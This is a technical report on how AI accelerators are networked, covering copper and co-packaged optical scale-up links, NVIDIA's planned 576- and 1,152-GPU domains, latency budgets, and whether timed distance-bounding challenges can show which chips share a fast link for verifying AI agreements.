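# Optical scale-up links, co-packaged optics and what it means for AI chips to be adjacent

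## How AI chips are wired together and what a timing test measures

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the matrix multiplications used to train and run neural networks. The largest models need many accelerators, which data centres connect with two kinds of network. A very fast network links a small group of chips so that they work almost like a single processor, and a slower one links the groups into a cluster. For years the fast network ran over copper links a metre or two long, so chips that shared a fast link were also physically close together. Optical links can carry the same bandwidth over tens or hundreds of metres. The newest form, co-packaged optics, converts between electrical and optical signals inside the switch or processor package instead of in a plug-in module.

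Engineers care about this change because it affects speed and power. It also matters to people designing ways to check what a company or government does with its AI chips, because a short signal delay between two chips looks like a natural sign that a fast link joins them.

### Why one model needs many chips

*Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI models and the hardware used to train them have grown. The original transformer of 2017 had 65 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and its developers trained it on one machine with eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of accelerator. Recent frontier models have on the order of a trillion parameters and are trained on clusters the size of a data centre.

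Memory limits alone force large models to be split across chips. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 1.34 terabytes at two bytes each. A GPU of NVIDIA's Rubin generation has up to 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so five of them could hold the parameters but would have little room left for the working data of a calculation. Training needs even more memory to store intermediate results and the running statistics that guide each update.

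The usual remedy is to split the model across GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of the same layer, and the GPUs exchange partial results before starting the next one. Many recent models are also mixtures of experts. Each layer holds several alternative sub-networks, and a small router sends every token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them, which may sit on other GPUs. Bernadskiy and colleagues cite measurements in which this expert traffic took 47% of the time of a forward pass, even over a fast 7,200-gigabit-per-second network. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that one copy of a model spreads over dozens to the low hundreds of accelerators in both training and serving.

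Training adds a second kind of traffic. Many copies of the model work on different data, and at the end of every step they combine their gradients, the corrections each has computed for the parameters. For DeepSeek-R1, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that each copy sends 1.34 terabytes per step and receives the same amount. With a ten-second step, sending and receiving together average about 260 gigabytes per second.

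### The scale-up and the scale-out network

The scale-up network carries the traffic inside one copy of a model. It consists of the fastest links among the chips, which let a group of them, called a scale-up domain, share memory and work almost as one processor. NVIDIA's scale-up link is NVLink, and a switch chip called NVSwitch joins many NVLink ports. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that NVIDIA lists as in full production, 72 GPUs form one domain. According to NVIDIA's technical account of the Rubin platform, each GPU has 3.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth over NVLink 6, the current generation, and can reach any other GPU through a single switch. Software can treat the rack as one large accelerator.

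The scale-out network joins scale-up domains into a cluster, over Ethernet or InfiniBand (a networking standard common in supercomputers). Each Rubin GPU has 1.6 terabits per second of scale-out bandwidth in each direction. NVLink 6 provides 14.4 terabits per second each way, nine times as much. NVIDIA's published figures can't be compared directly because it counts NVLink in bytes and adds both directions together, but counts the scale-out adapter in bits and in one direction.

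The table compares the two. The bandwidths are NVIDIA's figures for Vera Rubin. The ranges for size, latency and energy come from Bernadskiy and colleagues at Lightmatter, which sells optical interconnects. These ranges describe the networks in general, and some products will fall outside them.

| | Scale-up | Scale-out |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per GPU, one way | 14.4 Tb/s | 1.6 Tb/s |
| GPUs joined | under 1,024 (72 in an NVL72) | over 100,000 |
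| Latency | 100–250 nanoseconds | 2–10 microseconds |
| Energy | under 5 picojoules per bit | 16 picojoules per bit |
| Typical traffic | partial results and expert routing within one copy of a model | gradients between copies |

The slower network is fast enough for gradients. Seventy-two GPUs at 1.6 terabits per second each can together send 14.4 terabytes per second out of their rack. At that ideal rate, sending DeepSeek-R1's 1.34 terabytes of gradients takes about a tenth of a second, and it happens once per ten-second step. But the exchanges inside a layer happen at every layer, and all the GPUs that share the layer wait for them, so engineers try to keep those exchanges inside a scale-up domain.

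Scale-up and scale-out links have differed in reach as much as in bandwidth. Passive copper carries signals at current scale-up speeds for only about a metre, which has kept scale-up domains wired with copper to one or two racks. Scale-out links have long used optical fibre to run hundreds of metres across a data centre. Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack-Scale AI Architecture* (2026) describes NVIDIA's largest standard configuration for Rubin as eight NVL72 racks with 576 GPUs in total, but each NVLink domain still has only 72 GPUs.

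### Why an outsider would want to know which chips share a fast link

Suppose an inspector counts 576 GPUs in a hall. They could be eight machines of 72 GPUs or, if someone built a scale-up network that large, one machine of 576. The difference matters for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies partly on the fact that large models are much easier to train across thousands of chips with high bandwidth between them. Bernadskiy and colleagues modelled the training of mixture-of-experts models with more than a trillion parameters and found that their larger optical domain cut training time by a factor of 2.7 compared with an electrical design. The simulation was done by the firm that sells the optical parts, so the exact factor is somewhat suspect, but it would be surprising if a larger domain gave no advantage.

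In the literature on verification, the prover is the party that makes a claim, such as a company or government, and the verifier is the party that checks it, such as an agency or international body (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). A prover might claim that a training run used a certain number of operations. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that such a claim means little unless the verifier also learns which devices took part, since a prover could report on only some of its chips.

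Two further uses require opposite proofs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that an owner who can show that its chips form only small clusters, with little bandwidth to the outside, might escape closer scrutiny of what it runs on them. A data centre operator might instead want to show that all the chips it bought are networked together on site and that none has gone elsewhere. The small-cluster owner has the harder task, because proving that links are absent is harder than proving that they exist. Several proposals go further and would limit how many chips a group may contain.

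The simplest way to learn the layout would be to query the operator's own management software, which already maps the cluster, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that this would work with a dishonest operator because it is unclear whether anyone could secure such software against cheap tampering. A server's main processor can identify its own network interfaces, and a switch can identify the devices plugged into it, but neither can map the whole cluster. These limits make a check that two chips can run between themselves appealing.

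### Attestation, and the question it leaves open

The verifier first has to establish which chip it is dealing with. It does this through attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity, firmware or configuration that a distant party can check. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published in January 2023 by the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, divides the work among three roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester.

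The cryptography is ordinary public-key signing. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the chip generates a pair of keys, shares the public one in advance and keeps the private one inside a security module. It then takes measurements of itself, such as which firmware it has loaded, and signs them with the private key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the measurements came from that device and that nobody altered them on the way. NVIDIA runs a service of this kind to verify that a GPU and its firmware are genuine.

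A signature is equally valid however far it has travelled. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) points out that vendor attestation in general therefore does not cover where a machine physically is. Proving that a GPU and its firmware are authentic does not show what is connected to the other end of its cables either. To estimate distance, the verifier also has to measure time.

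### The timed challenge and its distance formula

Let chip A be one that the verifier trusts and chip B the one whose distance is in question. The exchange runs as follows.

1. Chip A draws an unpredictable number, sends it to chip B and starts a timer.
2. Chip B computes a reply from that number and a secret that only chip B holds, and sends it back.
3. Chip A stops the timer when the reply arrives, and the verifier checks that the reply is correct.

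The number has to be unpredictable because chip B could otherwise reply before the challenge arrived and appear closer than it is. Without the secret, another device next to chip A could answer for chip B.

The timer gives the round-trip time, or RTT. During that time the signal travelled the distance d twice, and chip B spent some time on its reply. No signal outruns light in a vacuum, whose speed is c, about 30 centimetres per nanosecond. If t is the shortest possible reply time, then at most RTT − t was left for travel, and half of that for each direction:

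d ≤ c × (RTT − t) / 2

If the RTT is 100 nanoseconds and t is set to zero, chip B is at most 15 metres away, because light covers 30 metres in that time. This is only an upper limit, and chip B may be much closer, since circuits and switches use up part of the 100 nanoseconds in any real link.

Both constants need care when the prover may cheat. Suppose the verifier sets t to 60 because chip B's standard circuit takes 60 nanoseconds to reply. The ceiling falls to 6 metres. If the prover has built a circuit that replies in 20 nanoseconds, the true ceiling is 12 metres, and chip B can be twice as far away as the verifier believes. Every nanosecond of error in t changes the ceiling by 15 centimetres. Setting t to zero is safe but gives a looser ceiling.

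The choice of signal speed raises a similar problem. Light in ordinary glass fibre travels at about two thirds of c, so the same 100 nanoseconds would give a ceiling of about 10 metres. Alpay and Alpay use the fibre speed to locate rented GPUs over the internet. They draw a circle around each vantage point with a radius of half the RTT times two thirds of c. The closest probe had an RTT of 0.79 milliseconds, which placed its target within 79 kilometres. The fibre speed is reasonable for a machine on the public internet, but a prover who sent the signal through air, for instance over a microwave link, could be farther away than the calculated limit, because radio waves in air travel at nearly c. A verifier who expects an adversary is safer using c.

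The method is called distance bounding, and it is much older than AI chips. *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994), a paper from the EUROCRYPT conference of 1993, introduced it to stop an attacker from relaying messages between an honest card and an honest terminal so that the terminal accepts a card that is really somewhere else. The protocol times single-bit replies, which take hardly any computation and so keep t small. The slow signature can wait until the timed part is over. A device that has to answer before it can hear from the real card guesses each bit correctly half the time, so it passes 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.

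### What the clock can and cannot settle

A timing test suits a prover who wants to show that two chips are close, but it is a poor way to show that they are far apart. Alpay and Alpay observe that a machine's operator can always add delay but cannot make the round trip shorter than the signal's travel time. A short round-trip time (RTT) is therefore strong evidence that whatever answered is near. A long RTT proves very little, because a neighbouring chip that waits before replying looks the same as a distant one.

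A timing test bounds the distance to whatever device replies, which may not be the AI chip. When Alpay and Alpay located a rented NVIDIA B200, they timed connections to an open network port on the machine, and the B200 took no part in the timed exchange. They tied the location to the GPU with a separate fingerprint, a map of small differences in memory delay across the chip. The fingerprint can help show that the same GPU is still there, but it does not show that the GPU sent the timed replies. For a test to bound the distance between two chips that are claimed to share a fast link, the circuit that replies and the secret it uses would both have to be inside the replying chip.

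The precision of a timing test depends heavily on the path the signal takes. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy of how regulators might detect smuggled chips, puts the accuracy of delay-based methods over the internet at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres. Alpay and Alpay's results span much the same range. When the rented machine measured its own delays to 30 public reference points, the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and the test wrongly accepted Reykjavik as a possible site for a machine in Sofia. With probes near the target, the test placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. Alpay and Alpay discarded one of those 169 probes because its delay was impossibly short for its distant registered position, which they attributed to an error in the recorded location. Two chips in one hall avoid the internet's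 congestion and detours, but timing them requires a clock that resolves nanoseconds instead of milliseconds, and the verifier still has to know where its own chip is.

A timing test can be used to infer that two chips are directly linked, on the reasoning that a short delay means they are near each other and that near chips are linked. Physics supports the first step, within the limits of the formula. The second step relied on fast links being short. With copper, a chip 10 metres away could not belong to the same scale-up domain, and a chip within a metre or so very probably did, because one domain often filled a rack. Both assumptions need to be re-examined for optical links. Two chips on a 50-metre optical scale-up link would need at least 490 nanoseconds for the round trip in glass fibre, so a test with a limit of 100 nanoseconds would reject them even though they are directly linked.

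## Why fast chip links were short and how optics lengthens them

Fast links stayed short because copper weakens an electrical signal more the faster the signal changes. A link consists of many lanes, each a pair of wires that carries bits as changes in voltage. Current scale-up lanes carry about 200 gigabits per second by sending about 100 billion symbols a second, each at one of four voltage levels representing two bits. A symbol lasts ten picoseconds and spans about two millimetres of wire. The receiver has to tell the four levels apart after the signal has crossed a chip package, a circuit board, several connectors and a cable.

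### Why copper reach shrinks as lanes get faster

At high frequencies, current crowds into the surface of a wire, which raises the wire's resistance, and the insulation absorbs more of the signal's energy. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review from Hewlett Packard Labs, also identifies interference between neighbouring lanes and reflections along the path as problems.

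Engineers express the loss in decibels, which add up along the path. Suppose the receiver can tolerate a total loss of L, the packages, boards and connectors use up F of it, and the cable loses a further a per metre. The longest workable cable is then

d = (L − F) / a

Both F and a rise with frequency, so the reach falls faster than the lane rate goes up. If L is 40 decibels, F is 15 and a is 25, the cable can be one metre long. If doubling the lane rate doubled both losses, F would be 30 and a would be 50, and the cable could be only 20 centimetres long. These numbers are invented, but Bernadskiy and colleagues expect a similar pattern, with the reach of passive copper shrinking from one metre at today's raw lane rate of 224 gigabits per second to tens of centimetres at 448.

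Engineers can recover some distance with a retimer, a chip that receives the weakened signal and sends out a clean copy, but each retimer uses power. An active electrical cable has retimers in its plugs. *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, describes how NVIDIA could use these cables to join four racks of LPX, a system built around inference chips from the company Groq. Each lane runs at 100 gigabits per second, half the NVLink rate, which helps the signal reach the next rack over copper.

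Designers could also add more lanes and keep each one slow, but the chip has little edge left for them. Huang and colleagues point out that memory stacks take up nearly the whole perimeter of an accelerator package. A GPU with Rubin's 3.6 terabytes per second of link bandwidth already needs 144 lanes, counting both directions.

The remaining option was to put the GPUs very close together, as in the single rack of an NVL72. Kyber, the rack NVIDIA designed to follow it, would hold 144 GPU packages. Its compute and switch trays plug into midplanes, which are large circuit boards in the middle of the rack. Patel and colleagues note that even within this rack, the path from the switches to the midplane is too long for ordinary board wiring, so NVIDIA uses small copper cables instead. They also describe a concept, not announced by NVIDIA, for joining two neighbouring Kyber racks with copper into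 a domain of 288 GPUs.

Packing chips densely makes them harder to power and cool. According to Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputer hardware, NVIDIA first showed Kyber in 2025 as a 600-kilowatt rack. That is five times the 120-kilowatt budget that Bernadskiy and colleagues give for the 72-GPU racks of 2024. The version NVIDIA showed in March 2026 seemed to have half the GPU density, and Lockwood was unsure how much power it needed.

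NVIDIA could have avoided the crowding by using optics for NVLink years ago, but they would have used too much power. Bernadskiy and colleagues cite an estimate NVIDIA gave at its 2024 GTC conference that pluggable optical modules would have needed 20 kilowatts just to drive the NVLink spine, the bundle of connections between the GPUs and switches of one rack. That is a sixth of the rack's power budget.

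A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, puts the NVLink bandwidth of a rack of that generation, Blackwell, at about 130 terabytes per second. That is about 520 terabits per second in each direction. Bernadskiy and colleagues assume 16 picojoules per bit for a conventional module, and every link needs a module at each end, so the total is

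520 terabits per second × 16 picojoules per bit × 2 ≈ 17 kilowatts

Rubin doubles the bandwidth, so the same modules would use about 33 kilowatts.

### Where light takes over from electricity

Every optical link starts and ends with an electrical signal. A laser supplies steady light, which a modulator varies to encode the bits. Fibre carries the light to a photodetector, which turns it back into current. The fibre loses little of the signal; Huang and colleagues give a loss of 4 to 6 decibels, including connectors, for standard data-centre paths of 100 metres to 2 kilometres. Much of the energy goes into the electronics at the two ends, so the designs differ mainly in how far the electrical signal travels before it reaches the modulator and which chip repairs it on the way.

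The conventional design is the pluggable module, which slots into the front panel of a switch or server. The electrical signal reaches it across a circuit board, which distorts the signal. A digital signal processor (DSP) in the module corrects the distortion and restores the signal's timing before the signal drives the modulator, and another DSP cleans up the signal on arrival. The module uses 16 picojoules per bit, and the circuits on the host chip that push the signal across the board use about 5, for a total of about 21. Standard modules reach from 500 metres to 2 kilometres, depending on the type. A technician can replace a broken one in moments, and modules from different makers work together. However, the DSPs add delay and use power, and Huang and colleagues consider them unacceptable in scale-up networks for both reasons.

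A linear pluggable module sits in the same slot and converts the signal at the same place, but it has no DSP, so the switch or GPU has to send a signal clean enough to drive the modulator directly. Removing the DSP cuts the module's share to about 8 picojoules per bit and the total to 13. But engineers have to design the module and the host chip together, so an operator can no longer put any module into any slot. The energy figure is for a type called DR8, which industry standards specify for 500 metres of fibre. Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026) forecasts that the Vera Rubin platform will use linear modules on its scale-out network adapters.

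Co-packaged optics places the optical engine, which holds the modulators and photodetectors, millimetres from the chip, so electrical signals no longer have to cross the board. The laser usually stays outside the package, where it runs cooler and a technician can replace it. Bernadskiy and colleagues count 7 picojoules per bit for the engine and laser and 12 with the host circuits, slightly less than the 13 for a linear module. In common layouts, the engine sits beside the chip on an ordinary package substrate, where the wires between them have to fan out and the chip still needs strong circuits to drive them.

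Saving more energy depends on moving the optical engine even closer to the compute chips. Lightmatter, where Bernadskiy and colleagues work, stacks the electronics directly on the optics, and the company's own figures for its product total between 3.3 and 4.3 picojoules per bit. In October 2026, NVIDIA showed a prototype that moves the optical engine onto the silicon layer carrying the compute chips (Rojas, 2026, *Nvidia unveils optical interposer chip prototype for future AI servers*). NVIDIA intends it for systems after 2028.

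The table compares these designs with copper. The energy figures come from Bernadskiy and colleagues and include the host circuits. The power figures are the energy figures multiplied by the 14.4 terabits per second that a Rubin GPU sends over NVLink, and they cover only the GPU's end of the link.

| Link | Where electricity becomes light | Energy per bit | Power per GPU | Typical reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
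| Passive copper | nowhere | about 5 pJ | 72 W | about 1 m |
| Pluggable module with DSP | module at the front panel | 21 pJ | 302 W | 500 m to 2 km |
| Linear pluggable module | module at the front panel | 13 pJ | 187 W | about 500 m |
| Co-packaged optics | inside the chip's package | 12 pJ | 173 W | hundreds of metres |

Co-packaging makes optics small and power-efficient enough to serve a scale-up network, which has nine times the bandwidth of scale-out. It uses the same fibre as a pluggable module, so it does not make light travel farther. Some vendors advertise a reach of one kilometre for co-packaged scale-up links. The loss budget makes this plausible for the component, but few operators would want a scale-up link that long, because travel alone would add 4.9 microseconds each way to a type of network whose usual latency is 100 to 250 nanoseconds.

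The design has drawbacks that explain why copper persists. Yi and Wilkerson (2026) point out in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics* that optical transceivers are among the parts that data centres replace most often. If one fails inside a package, the operator may have to replace the whole package or board. Heat is also a problem because the optics share a package with a chip that gives off hundreds of watts. Many designs use microring modulators, tiny silicon rings tuned to one wavelength of light. According to Huang and colleagues, that wavelength drifts by 80 picometres for every degree of warming, so each ring needs a heater and a control loop to keep its wavelength steady. Yi and Wilkerson suggest that some designers will settle for placing the optical engine near the package instead of in it.

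### Which networks use optics today

Two large companies already run scale-up networks over fibre without co-packaged optics. One is Huawei, whose CloudMatrix 384 joins up to 384 accelerators in one domain, with optical links throughout. Bernadskiy and colleagues put its total bandwidth at over a petabit per second and say it uses pluggable modules. Huawei thus accepted the kind of power use that NVIDIA had rejected, in exchange for a domain five times larger than NVIDIA's.

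Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) use a different layout, a torus, in which each chip connects directly to its neighbours in a grid whose edges wrap around. A TPU v4 pod had 4,096 chips in racks of 64, with copper links inside each rack and fibre between racks. The fibre ran through optical circuit switches, which redirect light with small mirrors.

NVIDIA's production racks still use copper for scale-up. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports Rubin racks running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud. According to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*, Ian Buck of NVIDIA said the company was producing more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. At 72 GPUs each, that is more than 72,000 GPUs a month in scale-up domains no larger than one rack. NVIDIA has also built an optical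 prototype, Polyphe, that links 576 Blackwell GPUs with pluggable modules. Patel and colleagues had earlier worked out a similar design and found that the modules raised the cost of parts so much that the design made no economic sense.

The co-packaged switches that NVIDIA began shipping in 2026 serve the scale-out network. According to Counterpoint Research, NVIDIA introduced its first two in 2025, Quantum-X800 for InfiniBand and Spectrum-X800 for Ethernet, each with up to 144 ports of 800 gigabits per second. In mid-2026, Gilad Shainer, a senior vice president for networking at NVIDIA, told reporters that a newer Spectrum-X switch with up to 400 terabits per second had started shipping to close partners. He said NVIDIA would expand production in the second half of the year (*研發走向量產！輝達結盟台積電布局CPO交換器 下半年產能點火*, from the Taiwanese news site udn).

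Other reports fit that timing. TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA Optics on Interposer* reports that the laser makers Lumentum and Coherent expect their scale-out revenue from co-packaged optics to start in the second half of 2026, with scale-up volumes to follow. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA reportedly takes Foxconn’s entire CPO rack supply ahead of Computex* gives an unconfirmed estimate of about 50,000 optical switch racks from Foxconn over 2026 and 2027. Even if that number is right, it is weak evidence of how many GPUs share a scale-up domain. If an inspector found co-packaged switches in a data centre in 2026, they would most likely be part of the slower scale-out network.

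Shainer also said that NVIDIA uses copper wherever it works. He called copper cheap, very reliable and low in power, and said that it remained the first choice for NVLink inside the rack. Links between racks use optics. Co-packaging has not displaced pluggable modules, even between racks. In October 2026 NVIDIA and Cisco announced a new pluggable format for 400-gigabit lanes, described in Investing News Network's *NVIDIA and Cisco Introduce New Pluggable Optics Form Factor*.

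### The planned domains of 576 and 1,152 GPUs

NVIDIA's first scale-up system with co-packaged optics is the NVL576, which it announced in March 2026 for Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin. Patel and colleagues describe it as eight racks of 72 GPUs. Copper connects the GPUs to the switches inside each rack, and co-packaged optics connects the switches of different racks. The GPUs have no fibre attached, so each one is still within copper reach of its first switch. Counterpoint Research notes that the optical switches process data electronically and use light only to move it between racks.

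The NVL576 needs two layers of switches because of the number of ports on each switch, not because of distance. In a single-layer network, every GPU needs a port on every switch, so the domain can't have more GPUs than a switch has ports. Patel and colleagues give 144 ports of 200 gigabits per second as the maximum for the current switch design. A larger domain needs either a switch with more ports or a second layer.

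The name NVL576 is easy to misread because it refers to a single domain with as many GPUs and racks as NVIDIA's standard installation of eight separate NVL72 domains. In 2025, as Lockwood's notes show, the name instead referred to a single Kyber rack, because NVIDIA then counted each of the four chips in a package as a GPU.

Patel and colleagues expect NVIDIA to build the NVL576 in low volume, for testing. They expect co-packaged optics for scale-up to reach real volume with the NVL1152, which would combine eight Kyber racks of 144 GPUs each. NVIDIA plans the NVL1152 for Feynman, the generation after Rubin, due in 2028.

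It is uncertain whether the NVL1152 will keep copper inside the rack, and NVIDIA's statements conflict. Its technical blog, as quoted by Patel and colleagues, describes optical interconnects "for rack-to-rack scale-up", which suggests copper within each rack. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, told financial analysts the same week that the NVL1152 would be "all CPO". In his keynote the day before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs*, he had promised Kyber both with copper scale-up and with co-packaged scale-up.

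Analysts also disagree. Patel and colleagues assume copper inside the rack because of cost, reliability and ease of manufacture, though they add that the plan could easily change. Counterpoint Research expects Feynman GPUs to have optics in their own packages, which would eventually lead to all-optical domains of about 2,304 GPUs.

The planned bandwidth somewhat supports the optical view. Chen reports a target of more than one petabyte per second per rack for Feynman. If a rack holds 144 GPUs, that is about 7 terabytes per second per GPU, twice Rubin's rate. To deliver it over copper, NVIDIA would have to double the speed of each lane, which cuts the reach to tens of centimetres, or fit twice as many lanes along an already crowded edge. Patel and colleagues say NVIDIA has not managed to double the lane speed, so they expect the copper version to have unimpressive bandwidth. Selling both versions,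 as Huang's keynote implied, would resolve the conflict.

Where the optics go affects how reliably distance shows which GPUs are linked. With copper inside the rack, each GPU must still sit within about a metre of a switch, and the racks remain recognisable units of 72 or 144 GPUs. With optics in the GPU's own package, the owner could put any GPU in the domain in any rack.

The schedule has become less certain since March. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped by more than a year, to 2028, because its midplane was hard to manufacture. According to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, the firm also expected the NVL576 to be late or limited to small volumes. SemiAnalysis said NVIDIA had cancelled a fallback design joining two 72-GPU racks after cloud companies objected to its awkward layout and the work of running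 it.

NVIDIA denied the delay and said its roadmap had not changed (TechNews, *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認*, 2026). *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reported that some suppliers in Taiwan expected little effect on NVIDIA's chip plans. A week later, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin systems but did not address the reported Kyber delay (Shilov, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, 2026). The delay is unconfirmed but credible, because SemiAnalysis named a specific part and problem, while NVIDIA's reply was general. If it is real, NVIDIA domains larger than 72 GPUs will probably be rare until 2028.

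### How long the cables are

The distances in these systems are much shorter than the optics would allow. Data-centre racks are usually about 60 centimetres wide, so if the eight racks of an NVL576 stood side by side, the centres of the first and last would be 4.2 metres apart. Running the fibre up to an overhead tray and back down might add two metres at each end, so the longest run would be eight or nine metres, or about ten with slack. If the second layer of switches stood in the middle of the row, the longest run would be closer to six.

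An NVL1152 would take more space. Lockwood expects a separate power rack next to every Kyber rack, which makes sixteen cabinets. With the same allowance for the climb, the longest fibre would be about 12 to 15 metres. A TPU v4 pod has 64 racks of chips, which must stand in several rows, so its longest fibres are probably tens of metres long.

These are all estimates based on rack size, and actual routes vary. They fit the ranges that Huang and colleagues give, which are millimetres to several metres for today's scale-up links and one metre to two kilometres for scale-out links. Ten metres of fibre adds 49 nanoseconds in each direction, a modest addition to the delay of a scale-up network.

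Operators prefer these lengths because shorter fibre is cheaper to install and adds less delay. An optical link designed for 500 metres works just as well over ten, and an owner could put the eight racks of one domain in different halls of the same building if the switches tolerate the extra delay.

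## Where the nanoseconds go in an optical link

How much an owner loses by stretching a scale-up link depends on how long the link already takes. The one-way delay of a fibre link is

T = F + 4.9 × L

where T is in nanoseconds and L is the length of the fibre in metres. F is the fixed latency, which covers the circuits at both ends and any switch in between.

A signal takes nearly as long to travel through copper as through fibre. APNIC's *Scale up fabrics* (2025), an article on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet registry, gives a delay of 23 nanoseconds for five metres of the copper cable used in racks, or 4.6 nanoseconds per metre. Five metres of fibre takes 24.5 nanoseconds. Optics lets engineers build longer links, though, and a signal on a 50-metre link spends 245 nanoseconds in the fibre.

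The common claim that optics adds little latency is therefore a claim about F. Vendors' general descriptions don't show whether it is true. Bernadskiy and colleagues rate latency as high for conventional pluggable modules, medium for linear ones and low for co-packaged optics, but give no numbers. NVIDIA, on its page about co-packaged Ethernet switches, also gives no delay for the optics and attributes lower latency to needing fewer layers of switches.

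### What the circuits at each end do

Chips move data internally over many slow parallel wires, but a link must send that data over a few fast lanes. *DICE* (2026) presents a simulator of this process for links between the small chips inside one processor package. The sender adds redundant bits that let the receiver repair errors, a technique called forward error correction. A serialiser merges the parallel bits into one fast stream, which the sender transmits using four signal levels. The receiver identifies the levels, a deserialiser converts the stream back into parallel bits, and a decoder repairs the errors. Data sent between servers and racks goes through the same steps.

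Error correction has a minimum delay that faster circuits can't remove, because the decoder can't finish a block of data until the whole block has arrived. Kalyanasundharam (2025), in *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification*, describes the blocks used by UALink, an open standard for scale-up links whose backers include AMD, Google and Microsoft. Each block has 680 bytes, of which 640 carry data and its header. A lane runs at 212.5 gigabits per second, so one block takes

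680 × 8 bits ÷ 212.5 gigabits per second = 25.6 nanoseconds

to arrive on a single lane, or 6.4 nanoseconds on a port with four lanes.

Ethernet often lengthens the wait by interleaving, which means the sender mixes the bits of several blocks. A burst of errors then damages each block a little instead of ruining one, but the receiver has to wait for all the blocks. According to APNIC, standard Ethernet often mixes four, which takes 25.6 nanoseconds on a four-lane port. UALink lets designers mix two blocks or none, which cuts the wait to 12.8 or 6.4 nanoseconds but weakens protection against bursts. *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking* (Vaidya, 2026) explains that Broadcom, which makes Ethernet switch chips, uses a shorter code called RS272 for scale-up networks.

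The decoder's arithmetic takes more time. *High Speed Optical Interconnect*, a page by a cable and optical module vendor, puts standard error correction at 50 to 100 nanoseconds per hop at 800 gigabits per second. The vendor doesn't explain how it got this figure, but it is compatible with APNIC's rough estimate of 150 nanoseconds for all the link circuits at the two ends of one cable.

Copper links need these circuits too. The same vendor measured 85 to 110 nanoseconds of added delay, including error correction, on its own copper cables with retimers. Most of the fixed latency on a fast link would therefore remain without the optics.

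### What the optics add

In a conventional pluggable module, the main source of extra delay is the digital signal processors (DSPs). Ramachandra and Rezaie (2026) point out in *Linear Pluggable Optics* that linear modules, which have no DSPs, have lower delay but a higher error rate and a shorter reach. A compromise design keeps the DSP only in the sending path.

*1.6 t optical transceiver reduces latency*, a sales page on the same vendor's site, gives the only figures. It lists 8 to 10 nanoseconds for a digital module and less than 0.25 for a linear one with circuits from the chip company Semtech. A link has a module at each end, so the two DSPs would add 16 to 20 nanoseconds, about the time light takes to travel through three or four metres of fibre. A DSP can also run error correction, as Huang and colleagues note, and that would take longer. But even at three times the vendor's figure,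 the two DSPs would add no more delay than about 12 metres of fibre.

Huang and colleagues object to DSPs in scale-up networks partly because their delays are uneven, and a group of processors has to wait for its slowest link. Paterson and Cook (2023), in *Module latency and impact on timing performance*, told telecoms engineers that a module's delay can vary from run to run, drift while in service and differ between sending and receiving. The Mobile Optical Pluggables Alliance, an industry group, proposed limiting the constant part of the timing error to ±2 or ±4 nanoseconds per module, depending on the class of equipment, which is equivalent to 40 or 80 centimetres of fibre. Some error-correcting codes also add variation. *DICE* models a decoder whose delay changes from one run to the next because it works in repeated passes.

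### Intel's optical chip

Intel published an unusually detailed breakdown of an optical link in 2023, at the chip-design conference Hot Chips. *The First Direct Mesh-to-Mesh Photonic Fabric* (Howard, 2023) describes an eight-core research processor for analysing very large graphs, funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Optical chiplets in the processor's package connected it to other processors by fibre without a separate switch chip, so the network that joined the cores on one chip continued over the fibre to the next.

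The table follows a signal from a core on one processor to a core on another.

| Stage | Delay (ns) |
|---|---|
| Routing from the core to the edge of the sending chip | 35 |
| Sending interface | 12 |
| Unnamed stage, probably the sending optical chiplet | 8 |
| Fibre | 5 |
| Unnamed stage, probably the receiving optical chiplet | 8 |
| Receiving interface | 18 |
| Routing from the edge of the receiving chip to the core | 33 |

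The interfaces and the two unnamed stages add up to 46 nanoseconds, excluding the fibre. Routing inside the chips brings the total to 114. Intel labelled both totals as measured, but it worked them out from measuring points on the chips and the known cycle counts of its circuits. The fibre's 5 nanoseconds are purely calculated and correspond to a length of about one metre.

If the unnamed stages are the optical chiplets, turning electrical signals into light and back took at most 16 of the 119 nanoseconds between cores. Routing inside the two chips took 68. This supports the claim that optics adds little latency, at least inside the package.

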